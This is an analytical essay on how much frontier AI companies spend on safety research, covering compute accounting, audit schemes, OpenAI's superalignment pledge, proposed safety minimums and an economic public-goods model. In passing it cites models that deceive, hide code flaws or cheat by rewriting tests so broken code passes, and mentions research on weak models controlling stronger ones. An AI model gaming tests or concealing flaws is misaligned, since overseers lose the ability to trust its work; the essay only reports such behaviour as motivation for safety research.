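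The cost of AI labour also makes it harder to compare companies with outside groups. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the list prices charged to customers, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI pays only for the chips and electricity, which presumably cost less. Unless a developer offered a discount, a non-profit that wanted to give a researcher the same amount of AI help would have to spend three times the $200,000 assumed earlier for that researcher's pay.

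The $600,000 should not be added to the estimate of Anthropic's safety spending, even if its researchers use as much AI as OpenAI's. The 6% of R&D compute should already include what safety researchers use when they run agents on the company's chips.

### Which work counts as capabilities?

Safety research's share of compute includes work done by AI agents, but someone has to decide which computing jobs count as safety research. Most recent work on how to classify them comes from people who want to slow AI down, so they define capabilities work first and group safety research with everything else.

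Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of "capabilities activities". Cutting the compute used for these activities should slow AI progress substantially. It should still do so if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label. The definition should also be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it, even when they disagree about how useful a project is for capabilities.

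Westover and Sheffield don't count internal "narrow safety activities" or "narrow product development" as capabilities work. They count doubtful cases as capabilities, which they consider the safer error. They also want companies to keep serving outside users, because this spreads power and lets more people learn what the models can do.

Three hypothetical projects show how this would probably work. In the first, a team tests whether a finished model would hide a flaw in code if its instructions gave it a reason to. The team reports its findings and doesn't train a model, so this is narrow safety work.

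In the second, researchers stop a model from cheating on programming tasks. The model might, for example, rewrite the tests so that its broken code passes. Many safety researchers worry that a model that learns to cheat in training will behave badly elsewhere. But the fix also makes the model better at programming, which customers want, so the project counts as capabilities research.

The third is an add-on that lets an existing model work inside a spreadsheet. It is narrow product development if engineers only connect the model to the spreadsheet, but it becomes capabilities work if they also train the model to be better at arithmetic and planning.

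The first project could also change category. If another team used the tests of hidden flaws to train a better coding model, the project would have contributed to capabilities. The label assigned when the job ran would be wrong, even though nobody had misreported anything.

Westover and Sheffield suggest that dropping one or both of the narrow categories might make disputes easier to settle. That would make sense for a slowdown, but if narrow safety work counted as capabilities, a company's disclosure would contain no information about safety research. Companies would also have a reason to cut that research as they neared their limit.

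Exempting safety work has the opposite drawback, because it rewards companies for labelling other work as safety. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, addresses the same tension in laws that apply only above a certain development cost or amount of compute. It proposes seven principles for accounting standards that are meant to limit gaming without discouraging responsible work to reduce risks, which is much harder than writing standards that only limit gaming.

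### How an audited disclosure would work

Compute is more promising to check than staff or money. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or could soon. It notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter.

Dean and Larsen have the most detailed plan for doing this, which is meant to let a company prove that it is slowing down. The plan begins with the log of computing jobs, which records who ran each job and the chips and hours it used. For a research job, the log also points to the code and data, any agents the job started, and any agent that started it. For a job that answers customers, the log shows which model ran and whether the text later became training data. The company would normally keep the transcript too, unless the customer's contract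 forbids it.

These links between jobs would help with the problem of AI labour. If a safety researcher starts an agent that launches fifty experiments overnight, an auditor could use the links to trace all fifty back to the researcher, which an outsider can't do from a staff page.

The next step is to convert chip-hours into a common unit, and the result depends on the conversion rate. Suppose that capabilities teams use 6,000 hours on new chips and safety teams use 800 hours on old ones. Safety's share is 6.3% if a new chip is worth two old ones and 4.3% if it is worth three. Both rates could be defensible, since a new chip may be twice as fast at one kind of job and three times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the rates they use.

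Reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else. In Dean and Larsen's made-up disclosure, the company used 2% of its compute to answer customers' queries that later became training data. Dean and Larsen add that 2% to the 64% for capabilities R&D, for a total of 66%.

The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, and explains its methods and estimates its error rate. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random so that a project using twice as much compute is twice as likely to appear. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

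The random sample may be the most useful part for anyone interested in safety research. It would be likely to expose large sorting mistakes. If a tenth of the compute in the category belonged under capabilities, 30 independent draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one misplaced project. If a twentieth did, the chance would be 79%.

The sample would also help to separate safety research from other work in the same category. If all 30 projects came from "other R&D", which is 5.9% of the made-up company's R&D compute, and 12 of them were safety research, the best estimate would be that safety makes up 40% of the category, or 2.4% of R&D compute. The 90% interval is wide because the sample is small, from about 1.5% to 3.2%, but it would narrow over a year of reports.

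Lifland explains that an auditor would have to confirm that the visible compute went where the company says it did, and make sure that the company has no hidden compute. Both tasks are essential for a slowdown, but the second matters much less for a safety share. Suppose a company reports 100 units of R&D compute, six of them for safety. If it also had ten hidden units of capabilities research, its true safety share would be 5.5% instead of 6%. If instead three of the six safety units were really capabilities research, its true share would be only 3%.

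Lifland considers publication desirable but not strictly necessary for a slowdown, since an auditor could report privately to a government or to rival companies. But a confidential audit would be nearly useless to anyone trying to learn what the industry spends on safety.

Unaudited public figures are often impossible to check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that only 21% could be verified directly from the information released with them. Those claims were about the performance, safety and reliability of models, so the rate may differ for claims about resources. Anthropic's 6% probably couldn't be verified either, because outsiders can't see the records behind it.

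Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor key measures, including how the company allocates compute. If they can see individual computing jobs, they could check the 6% figure without waiting for the rest of the industry to agree on a scheme. The evaluators would also be doing safety work inside Anthropic without being on its payroll, which is another reason a headcount could be too low.

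### Is an error of 6% small enough?

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on capabilities research would put companies under strong pressure to get around it. With extra auditing, they estimate the error could stay at about 6% even under that pressure. That figure is tentative, since they published quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

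The match with Anthropic's safety share is a coincidence, but an error as large as the quantity being measured would make the measurement close to worthless. Whether the error is that large depends on what the 6% is a percentage of, and Dean and Larsen don't specify this in their summary of the estimate.

The table shows what each reading would mean for a company that reported using 6% of its R&D compute for safety. It assumes that R&D uses 68% of all compute, as in the made-up disclosure, and that the whole error comes from counting safety work as capabilities work or the reverse.

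| The error is 6% of | Error, in points of R&D compute | True safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 8.8 | 0–14.8% |
| R&D compute | 6.0 | 0–12% |
| Capabilities R&D compute | 5.6 | 0.4–11.6% |
| The safety figure itself | 0.4 | 5.6–6.4% |

The audit would be a useful check on safety spending only under the last reading, which seems the least likely. The scheme exists to verify a limit on capabilities research, so its error is more naturally read as a share of all compute or of capabilities compute. The error is small enough for that purpose. In the paper's example of a slowdown, the capabilities share drops from 66% to 20% of all compute, and that 46-point fall would be detectable even with an error of six points either way.

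The table treats errors in both directions as equally likely, but they wouldn't be if capabilities research were limited. A company that wanted to exceed the limit would gain by labelling some of its capabilities research as safety research, and would gain nothing from the reverse. A reported 6% would then be too high more often than too low. Without a limit, companies would have less incentive to misreport, though they could still overstate their safety research to look responsible.

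An auditor who cared mainly about safety research could check every large job labelled safety, which would mean reviewing about 6% of the company's R&D compute instead of all of it. This would catch capabilities work labelled as safety, but the auditor would still need to sample the other jobs to find safety work labelled as something else.

### What the law requires

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent US state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. But a company can explain in detail how it tests for dangerous capabilities without disclosing the resources involved, such as how many people do the testing.

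Dean and Larsen have California's SB 53 in mind for their disclosures. The law, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. It does not require them to publish their number of safety staff, their safety budget or the share of compute they use for safety. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and does not require these figures either.

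SB 53 could still be useful because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company is following its framework. If a developer chose to include a compute disclosure in its framework, a false number could bring a penalty. Dean and Larsen recommend starting this way, then moving the figures to documents that carry greater liability, such as financial reports. They expect executives and boards to order much more internal checking once legally responsible for the numbers. Anthropic's prospectus already carries that kind of liability, but it has no separate line for safety spending.

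The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering safety resources. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit their management to overseeing whether the people responsible for the most serious risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. The code sets no minimum and does not require signatories to publish the amounts. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The EU's AI Office receives the signatories' safety documents, so it may learn more about these resources than the public does. However, a company could meet the commitment without calculating what share of its resources goes to safety.

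## What shares have been promised or demanded?

No law sets a minimum for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, but within a year it had closed the team at the centre of that effort. Outsiders have since proposed shares ranging from 5% of compute to a third of research budgets.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post about a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align smarter systems. That plan needed far more chips than most safety research does.

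OpenAI promised to spend 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Whether the promised amount was small depends on how one reads OpenAI's wording.

"Secured to date" ties the amount to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge didn't have to grow with the company. The pledge could mean 20% of that compute in each of the four years, or 20% of one year's worth spread over all four. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so readers could easily take the pledge to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would acquire.

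Take a company that uses 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its total every year. (OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is triple its 2025 figure, so this growth rate is not far-fetched.)

| Year | Total compute | 20 units every year | 20 units spread over four years | 20% of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 60 (20%) |
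| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 540 (20%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 800 (20%) |

Under the most generous reading of the promise, alignment gets 40 times as much compute as under the least generous one. Under the least generous reading, the company could devote no compute to alignment for three years and then keep its entire promise with less than three days of its fourth-year compute.

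"Secured" is also vague, since it could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using or include those it had under contract. If the company in the example had contracts for another 200 units a year, counting them would raise the 20% share from 20 units to 60. The announcement also has no rule for counting mixed-purpose work, no auditor and no date for reporting progress.

### What happened to the team

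Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research.

A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source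 said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike, however, made the central complaint publicly. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

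It is harder to say that OpenAI had broken its promise, because only ten months of the four years had passed and the company could have meant to deliver most of the compute near the end. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with the bulk in the fourth year. The refused requests are better evidence than the shortfall, because a company that took the 20% target seriously could easily have moved towards it by granting the team's requests for more compute.

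In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman and asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. The company said that it would, and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. Altman made the same point on X, where he promised at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts.

The answer is partly consistent with the original post, in which OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But the original 20% was for aligning superintelligence, and the post described work on the safety of current models, misuse and bias as separate from what the new team would do. Replacing "superintelligence alignment" with "safety" lets that other work count toward the 20%. If a company spent 2% of its compute on aligning future systems, 4% on misuse classifiers and 14% on training current models to behave well, it would reach 20% under the new wording and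 2% under the old one.

OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it is keeping either version. The four years end in July 2027. Its compute has grown so much that it may well have already met the least demanding reading of the original pledge, perhaps without trying to.

### A third of research budgets

The best-known demand from outside the companies is larger and covers more kinds of work. In a May 2024 Science paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites this call and OpenAI's pledge as forerunners of the 2026 proposals.

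Bengio, Hinton and colleagues gave reasons for companies to spend much more on safety. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI papers were about safety, and they listed open problems, such as making models honest and understanding how they work, that greater capability alone might not solve. These reasons support a large increase, but the paper has no calculation that favours a third over a fifth or a half, so the fraction is best read as a judgement about priorities.

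If Anthropic devoted a third of its R&D compute to safety, that share would cost $6.7–10 billion a year. This estimate uses the same assumptions that put its safety compute at $1.2–1.8 billion a year and all of its R&D compute at $20–30 billion. If the total stayed the same, safety compute would grow to more than five times its present size, and the rest of R&D compute would shrink by 29%.

The increase would be much smaller under a looser definition of "safety and ethical use", which could include research on bias and much mixed-purpose work. In the earlier example, mixed-purpose work uses another 10% of R&D compute. Counting all of it would put Anthropic at 16%, about halfway to a third.

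A budget also includes pay, but a company couldn't reach a third by hiring alone. At Anthropic's average cost of $1.3 million per employee, $6.7 billion would pay for about 5,000 people, nearly as many as the whole company employed in September 2026.

### Minimum shares for published research

The 2026 demands came from a campaign to slow AI down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the speed of AI development. A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested some numbers.

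*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government require each company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. It suggests starting the safety minimum at about 5% and trying levels of 5–20% before raising it.

These percentages are shares of all compute. Under the 70–25–5 split, safety would get 83% of R&D compute, compared with 6% at Anthropic in July 2026. In money, the safety minimum is close to the demand for a third. At the third-quarter rate, 25% of Anthropic's compute bill is $10 billion a year, which is the top of the range calculated above for the one-third demand. The proposals differ much more in how much compute they leave for other research, which is $13–20 billion under the one-third rule and $2 billion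 under the 70–25–5 split.

A starting minimum of 5% would be far less disruptive. Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute is 3–4.5% of its total compute, which is already close to that level. Making that research public would be harder for Anthropic than reaching the minimum.

By default, a company would have to publish the results of everything it ran on the safety compute, along with the code. It could withhold pre-approved items, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and safety researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any progress on capabilities.

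The publication rule means auditors don't have to decide whether each project is really about safety. A company that used the safety compute for capabilities research would pay for all of the research and then have to share the results with its competitors, so it would do better to use the compute for safety research, as the rule intends.

Lifland and colleagues assume in their modelling that the 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capabilities research, which doubles the effective capabilities share from 5% to 10%. They want the minimum for safety to start low enough that a company spending all of it on capabilities would do no great harm.

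The publication rule could also make the safety research less useful. A team that wants to know whether the company's newest training method makes models deceptive needs to run that method, and the company won't want to publish it. Researchers might instead use older models and public code, and their results may not apply to the new method. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues also consider a private minimum. Auditors would check that the work is safety research and estimate how much it helps capabilities, which are judgments the publication rule avoids.

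Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised legal objections. One pointed out that no US statute mentions compute allocation, and estimated that a new law and its rules would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A third thought the weak point was auditors' access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has employee-level access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic allows it, and a company could withdraw that access just as an audit was about to constrain it. The law gives bank examiners their access, and a safety minimum would need similar legal backing to survive a dispute with the company.

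### Caps and conditional shares

Dean and Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, propose limiting capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They propose audited disclosures to show whether companies comply.

A cap doesn't guarantee anything for safety research, because the company can use the freed compute elsewhere. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, whose share of total compute rises by 32 percentage points, while the share for other R&D rises by seven. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would encourage companies that pass a risk threshold to move resources away from dangerous kinds of automated AI research, either towards making that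 research safer or towards wider use of AI.

Kokotajlo's own position is more drastic. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that he told Axios the leading companies should avoid using their computing power to improve models at all.

At least one proposal gives a basis for its number. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, bases its 25% on nuclear plants, where safety often makes up 20–30% of capital costs, by taking the midpoint of that range. The commitment would apply once models reached 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the hack that ptd uses as a benchmark for damage, scored 169.

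The nuclear comparison only weakly supports the 25% figure, because reactor engineers know fairly well which failures they are guarding against and spend much of their safety money on equipment such as containment buildings. The closer equivalent at an AI company would be safeguards and security, which most definitions of safety research exclude. ptd calls the figure "obviously, not enough" for such capable models, and defends it mainly as a modest commitment that companies might accept and that would set a precedent.

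### Using time instead of a larger share

A company can also do more safety research before AI reaches a dangerous level by taking longer to get there. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries safety researchers. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have much more to study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use that time for alignment.

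Delaying AI development can give safety research as much additional compute as raising its share would. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which AI would take 18 months, at full speed, to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. If a company used 100 units of compute a month and gave 6% to safety, safety research would get 108 units in that time. A one-year delay would raise this to 180 units, the same amount as a 10% share would provide without the delay. If the company's total compute was growing, the delay would add even more, because the additional months would come when the company had the most chips.

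Extra time also helps because some research has to happen in sequence. A team can't choose its second experiment until it has seen the results of the first, however many chips it has. But a slowdown doesn't oblige anyone to do safety research, and a company could use the extra year to build products.

People also disagree about how much time would be enough. Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China would allow without an international agreement.

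*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require a company to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days, during which it can still use the model for safety research. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, safety researchers would have a head start of two weeks in every 13.

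Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next large training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of its research continues. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Both criticisms address the size of the delay, not how much safety research Anthropic will do in the time it gains, which would also depend on its safety share.

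### Has any company committed to a number?

OpenAI is the only frontier developer known to have promised a share of its resources to safety. Anthropic's 6% was measured over one week, and the company could halve that share without breaking a promise. Its 14-day wait commits it to a length of time, not a share of resources.

Commercial pressure helps explain why there are so few promises. Mills notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public in September 2026, at valuations that depend on their models steadily improving. A company that reserved a fixed share of its chips for safety would have fewer left to improve its models, and a rival that made no such promise could overtake it. A requirement that applied to every company would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among American developers, but President Trump has said he won't slow AI down.

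| Promise or proposal | What counts | Out of what | Who would check | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% | Work on aligning superintelligence | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI's answer, summer 2024: at least 20% | Safety efforts across the company | Computing resources | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
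| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, May 2024: at least a third | Safety and ethical use | AI R&D budgets of companies and public funders | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026: 5% at first, later perhaps 25% | Safety research that the company publishes | All compute | Outside auditors with extensive access | Government enforcement |
| Dean and Larsen, November 2026: at most 15% | Capabilities work, including mixed-purpose work | All compute | Outside auditor | Liability for false disclosures, if the law provides it |
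| Anthropic, November 2026: 14 days | Time before a new frontier model can assist capabilities research | No total; the wait applies to each such model | Embedded outside evaluators | No formal penalty, since the wait is voluntary |

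## Does a small share show that too little is spent?

Most demands for a larger safety share rest on the same argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier developers put only a few percent of their research resources into safety.
2. The harms that safety research could prevent are enormous.
3. A company captures only a small part of the benefit of preventing them.
4. Therefore, companies do too little safety research.

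Estimates of staff, compute and money can show only how small a share goes to safety. Whether a company spends too little on safety depends on what another dollar of safety research would achieve, which a share doesn't measure. Smoke alarms might take up well under 1% of an office building's budget even if the building has all the alarms it needs.

The second premise isn't enough either, because a huge harm doesn't justify paying for research that would do nothing to prevent it. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that more research would noticeably reduce the risk.

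The third premise has better support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace, and that many potential harms would fall on people who aren't their customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research has high upfront costs and benefits that go partly to others, which is the usual argument for public research grants. It concludes that "we should strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research.

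### The test for a public good

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the standard test of whether enough is spent on a public good in 1954. A loaf of bread feeds only the person who eats it, so a buyer can compare its price with its value to them. Many people can benefit from the same unit of a public good, such as national defence, so the test is to add up what one more unit is worth to each of them. Society should keep buying until that sum falls to the cost of the next unit.

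Samuelson argued that neither markets nor voluntary contributions would supply the right amount of a public good. As Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*, this is because people can hide how much they value the good and let others pay for it. Samuelson thought the right amount existed in principle, but "the problem is how to 'find' it". Critics replied that few real goods are purely public, and Samuelson agreed that most are a mix of public and private. Safety research is also a mix, since a company gets some of the benefit of its own results.

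Bergstrom's *Allocation and Distribution* (2002) gives an example in which two people benefit equally from a public good, and one unit of it maximises their combined benefit. If one of them controls all the money and cares only about their own benefit, that person buys a quarter of a unit. Even a completely selfish buyer provides some of the good, so a company's funding of safety research is not evidence that it funds enough.

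### An example with numbers

Suppose that spending *x* dollars a year on safety research brings society a benefit of

*b* × ln(*x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a fixed sum of money. Every doubling of spending then adds the same benefit, about 0.69*b*, so each dollar does less good than the one before. The next dollar is worth *b* ÷ *x*. Society gains from extra spending until the next dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit, which happens at

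*x* = *b*.

A company that captures a fraction *s* of the benefit gets only *s* × *b* ÷ *x* from its next dollar, so it stops at

*x* = *s* × *b*.

If *b* is $10 billion and *s* is 5%, society would do best with $10 billion of safety research a year, but the company would spend only $0.5 billion. At that point, another dollar of spending would bring society $20 and the company $1. Raising spending to $10 billion would cost an extra $9.5 billion and bring society about $30 billion in benefits.

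Capabilities spending does not appear in this result. The table compares two imaginary companies, each the only one in its world and each with a *b* of $10 billion.

| | Safety spending | Capabilities spending | Safety share | Social benefit of the next safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 50% | $20 |
| Company B | $10 billion | $490 billion | 2% | $1 |

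Company A spends only a twentieth of the right amount on safety, even though its safety share is far higher than anyone has demanded, while Company B spends exactly the right amount with a share that looks far too low.

The values of *b* and *s* are invented. For a catastrophe that would cost the world $20 trillion, a *b* of $10 billion means that doubling safety spending would lower the chance of the catastrophe by about 0.035 percentage points, or 1 in 2,900. If the catastrophe also wiped out a company worth $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, the company would bear about 5% of the total loss.

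A catastrophe ten times as bad would raise *b* to $100 billion, if research still reduced its probability by the same amount. But shareholders can't lose more than the whole company, so *s* would fall to 0.5%. The company would still have reason to spend only $0.5 billion, even though society would need ten times as much as before. This is the best version of the popular argument, and it doesn't use the first premise.

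Even an exact figure for a company's spending wouldn't be enough to work out the size of the gap. Suppose Anthropic spends $1.5 billion a year on safety research, which is within the rough range estimated earlier, and follows the formula, so that *s* × *b* is $1.5 billion. It could be capturing 5% of a *b* of $30 billion, which would leave its spending $28.5 billion short, or half of a *b* of $3 billion, which would leave it $1.5 billion short.

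Capabilities spending could still matter by changing *b*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing to build very powerful AI. In the model, the danger rises with how capable their AI systems are and how fast they improve, so capabilities research creates more danger for safety research to prevent. If *b* were always a tenth of capabilities spending, the right amount of safety spending would also be a tenth of it, and the ratio between them would help show whether too little is spent. But someone would first have to show, using evidence other than the ratio, that a tenth is the correct fraction.

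### Free-riding between companies

Having more companies doesn't fix the problem. Suppose that five identical companies each capture 5% of the benefit, and that each can use the others' published research. Each company's benefit then depends on the total that all five spend. Once that total reaches $0.5 billion, the next dollar is worth less than a dollar to whichever company spends it, so they all stop at the same total that one company would spend alone.

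Together the five companies capture 25% of the benefit, so they would spend $2.5 billion if they decided jointly. Free-riding on one another therefore accounts for $2 billion of the shortfall. Profit-maximising companies would not spend the other $7.5 billion under any agreement among themselves, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry.

One way to make companies decide jointly is to require them to join a mutual insurer, an insurer owned by its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes this as effectively forcing AI companies into a joint venture on safety research. In the example, such a venture could raise spending from $0.5 billion to as much as $2.5 billion.

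The result is more lopsided when some companies benefit more than others. If one captures 5% of the benefit and the rest capture 2% each, the first pays the whole $0.5 billion and the others pay nothing. One company would then have a serious safety programme and the others almost none, even if all of them cared only about profit. The real companies' safety teams do vary a lot in size, although differences in their leaders' values presumably explain some of that.

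Outside money can also have less effect than its donors hope. *On the private provision of public goods* analyses this kind of game in general, including how far government provision "crowds out" private contributions. In the simple formula, the crowding out is complete. If a foundation gave $0.2 billion, the companies would cut their own spending by $0.2 billion, and the total would rise only once outside money exceeded $0.5 billion. In practice, crowding out is probably much weaker, because a university group often can't do the same work as a company team with access to unreleased models.

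### Safety research needs fewer chips

A good objection to the first premise is that safety research needs less compute than training a frontier model. Gan's model assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Under these assumptions, raising that share from 5% to 25% speeds up learning by only 62%. Gan chose these numbers rather than measuring them, but diminishing returns to compute seem likely.

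The objection doesn't affect the rest of the argument. If good safety research is cheap, the right amount to spend may be $2 billion instead of $10 billion, but a company that captures 5% of the benefit would still spend only a twentieth of that amount.

### Customers, courts and profits

Companies do earn money from some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such advice hurts the agencies' reputations but not the developer's. The developer still has a reason to make the model safer, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and the developer can negotiate for part of that added value in its fee.

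Tsoy finds that the developer may underinvest because it gets only part of the value. If extra training saved the agencies $10 million and the developer could bargain for half of that, the developer would pay for the training if it cost $4 million but not if it cost $7 million, though it would be worthwhile at either price. Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies, which generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

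Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, and the incentives to reduce them are probably weaker. An agency that buys a safer chatbot gets much of the benefit of its better advice, but only a tiny part of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe. The model is therefore a reason to worry less about ordinary product safety, but it has little bearing on catastrophic-risk research.

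Liability law could make up some of the difference. Mills reports that some people who are optimistic about AI point to civil or criminal liability for companies that fail to make their products safe. If the law made the company bear another 15% of the cost of a catastrophe, *s* in the formula would rise to 20% and spending would rise to $2 billion. But liability works best for accidents the company can survive. A company worth $965 billion can't pay $20 trillion in damages, and it may not exist after a catastrophe to pay anything. Someone would also have to trace the harm to the company.

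Minimum standards don't depend on the company surviving. In Tsoy's model, they raise safety investment, but strict ones cut profits so much that they might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Profit isn't the only motive. A company whose leaders care about strangers will act as if it captured more of the benefit, which may help explain Anthropic's spending. It is less clear how long that will last under pressure from competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risks may lose ground to those that put speed first.

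### When safety work speeds up capabilities

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Developers earn more from this research, so they fund more of it unprompted. But if it brings dangerous models sooner, society gains less from it and may even lose.

Two hypothetical projects each cost $10 million. The first uses human feedback to make a model more polite and more useful. It earns the company $15 million and gives everyone else $20 million of extra safety, but causes $30 million of harm by speeding up AI development. The second looks for signs of deception inside finished models. It earns the company $1 million and is worth $50 million to everyone else. The company funds the first and rejects the second, although society would be better off if it did the reverse.

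A company could therefore have a large safety budget and still underfund the kind of research that markets reward least. This makes the popular argument narrower but more plausible, and it makes a minimum share harder to design. In a companion paper on dividing compute between research and customers, Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a rule before knowing how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also advances capabilities.

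### Would more money buy more research?

In the formula, the second billion dollars already achieves less than the first, but actual returns might fall faster or more slowly. The table shows how much a company that captures 5% of the benefit would spend, with the best amount for society fixed at $10 billion.

| Drop in the value of the next dollar when spending doubles | Company's spending | Share of the best amount |
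|---|---|---|
| 29% | $25 million | 0.25% |
| 50% (the formula above) | $500 million | 5% |
| 75% | $2.2 billion | 22% |

The top row uses the same type of benefit curve as Bergstrom's example, in which a person who received half the benefit bought a quarter of the best amount. When returns fall quickly, the company stops closer to the best amount, because it has already done most of the useful work, but it always spends too little. Someone who thinks returns fall quickly may also think the best amount is well below $10 billion.

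There is some evidence that lack of money is not the only limit on safety research. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research on AI reliability and security, describes a shortage of people with the necessary technical skills and considerable uncertainty about which research directions would reduce risk most for a given effort. If a company raised its safety payroll by 50% but could find only 10% more qualified people, average pay would rise by 36% and the amount of research by little more than 10%.

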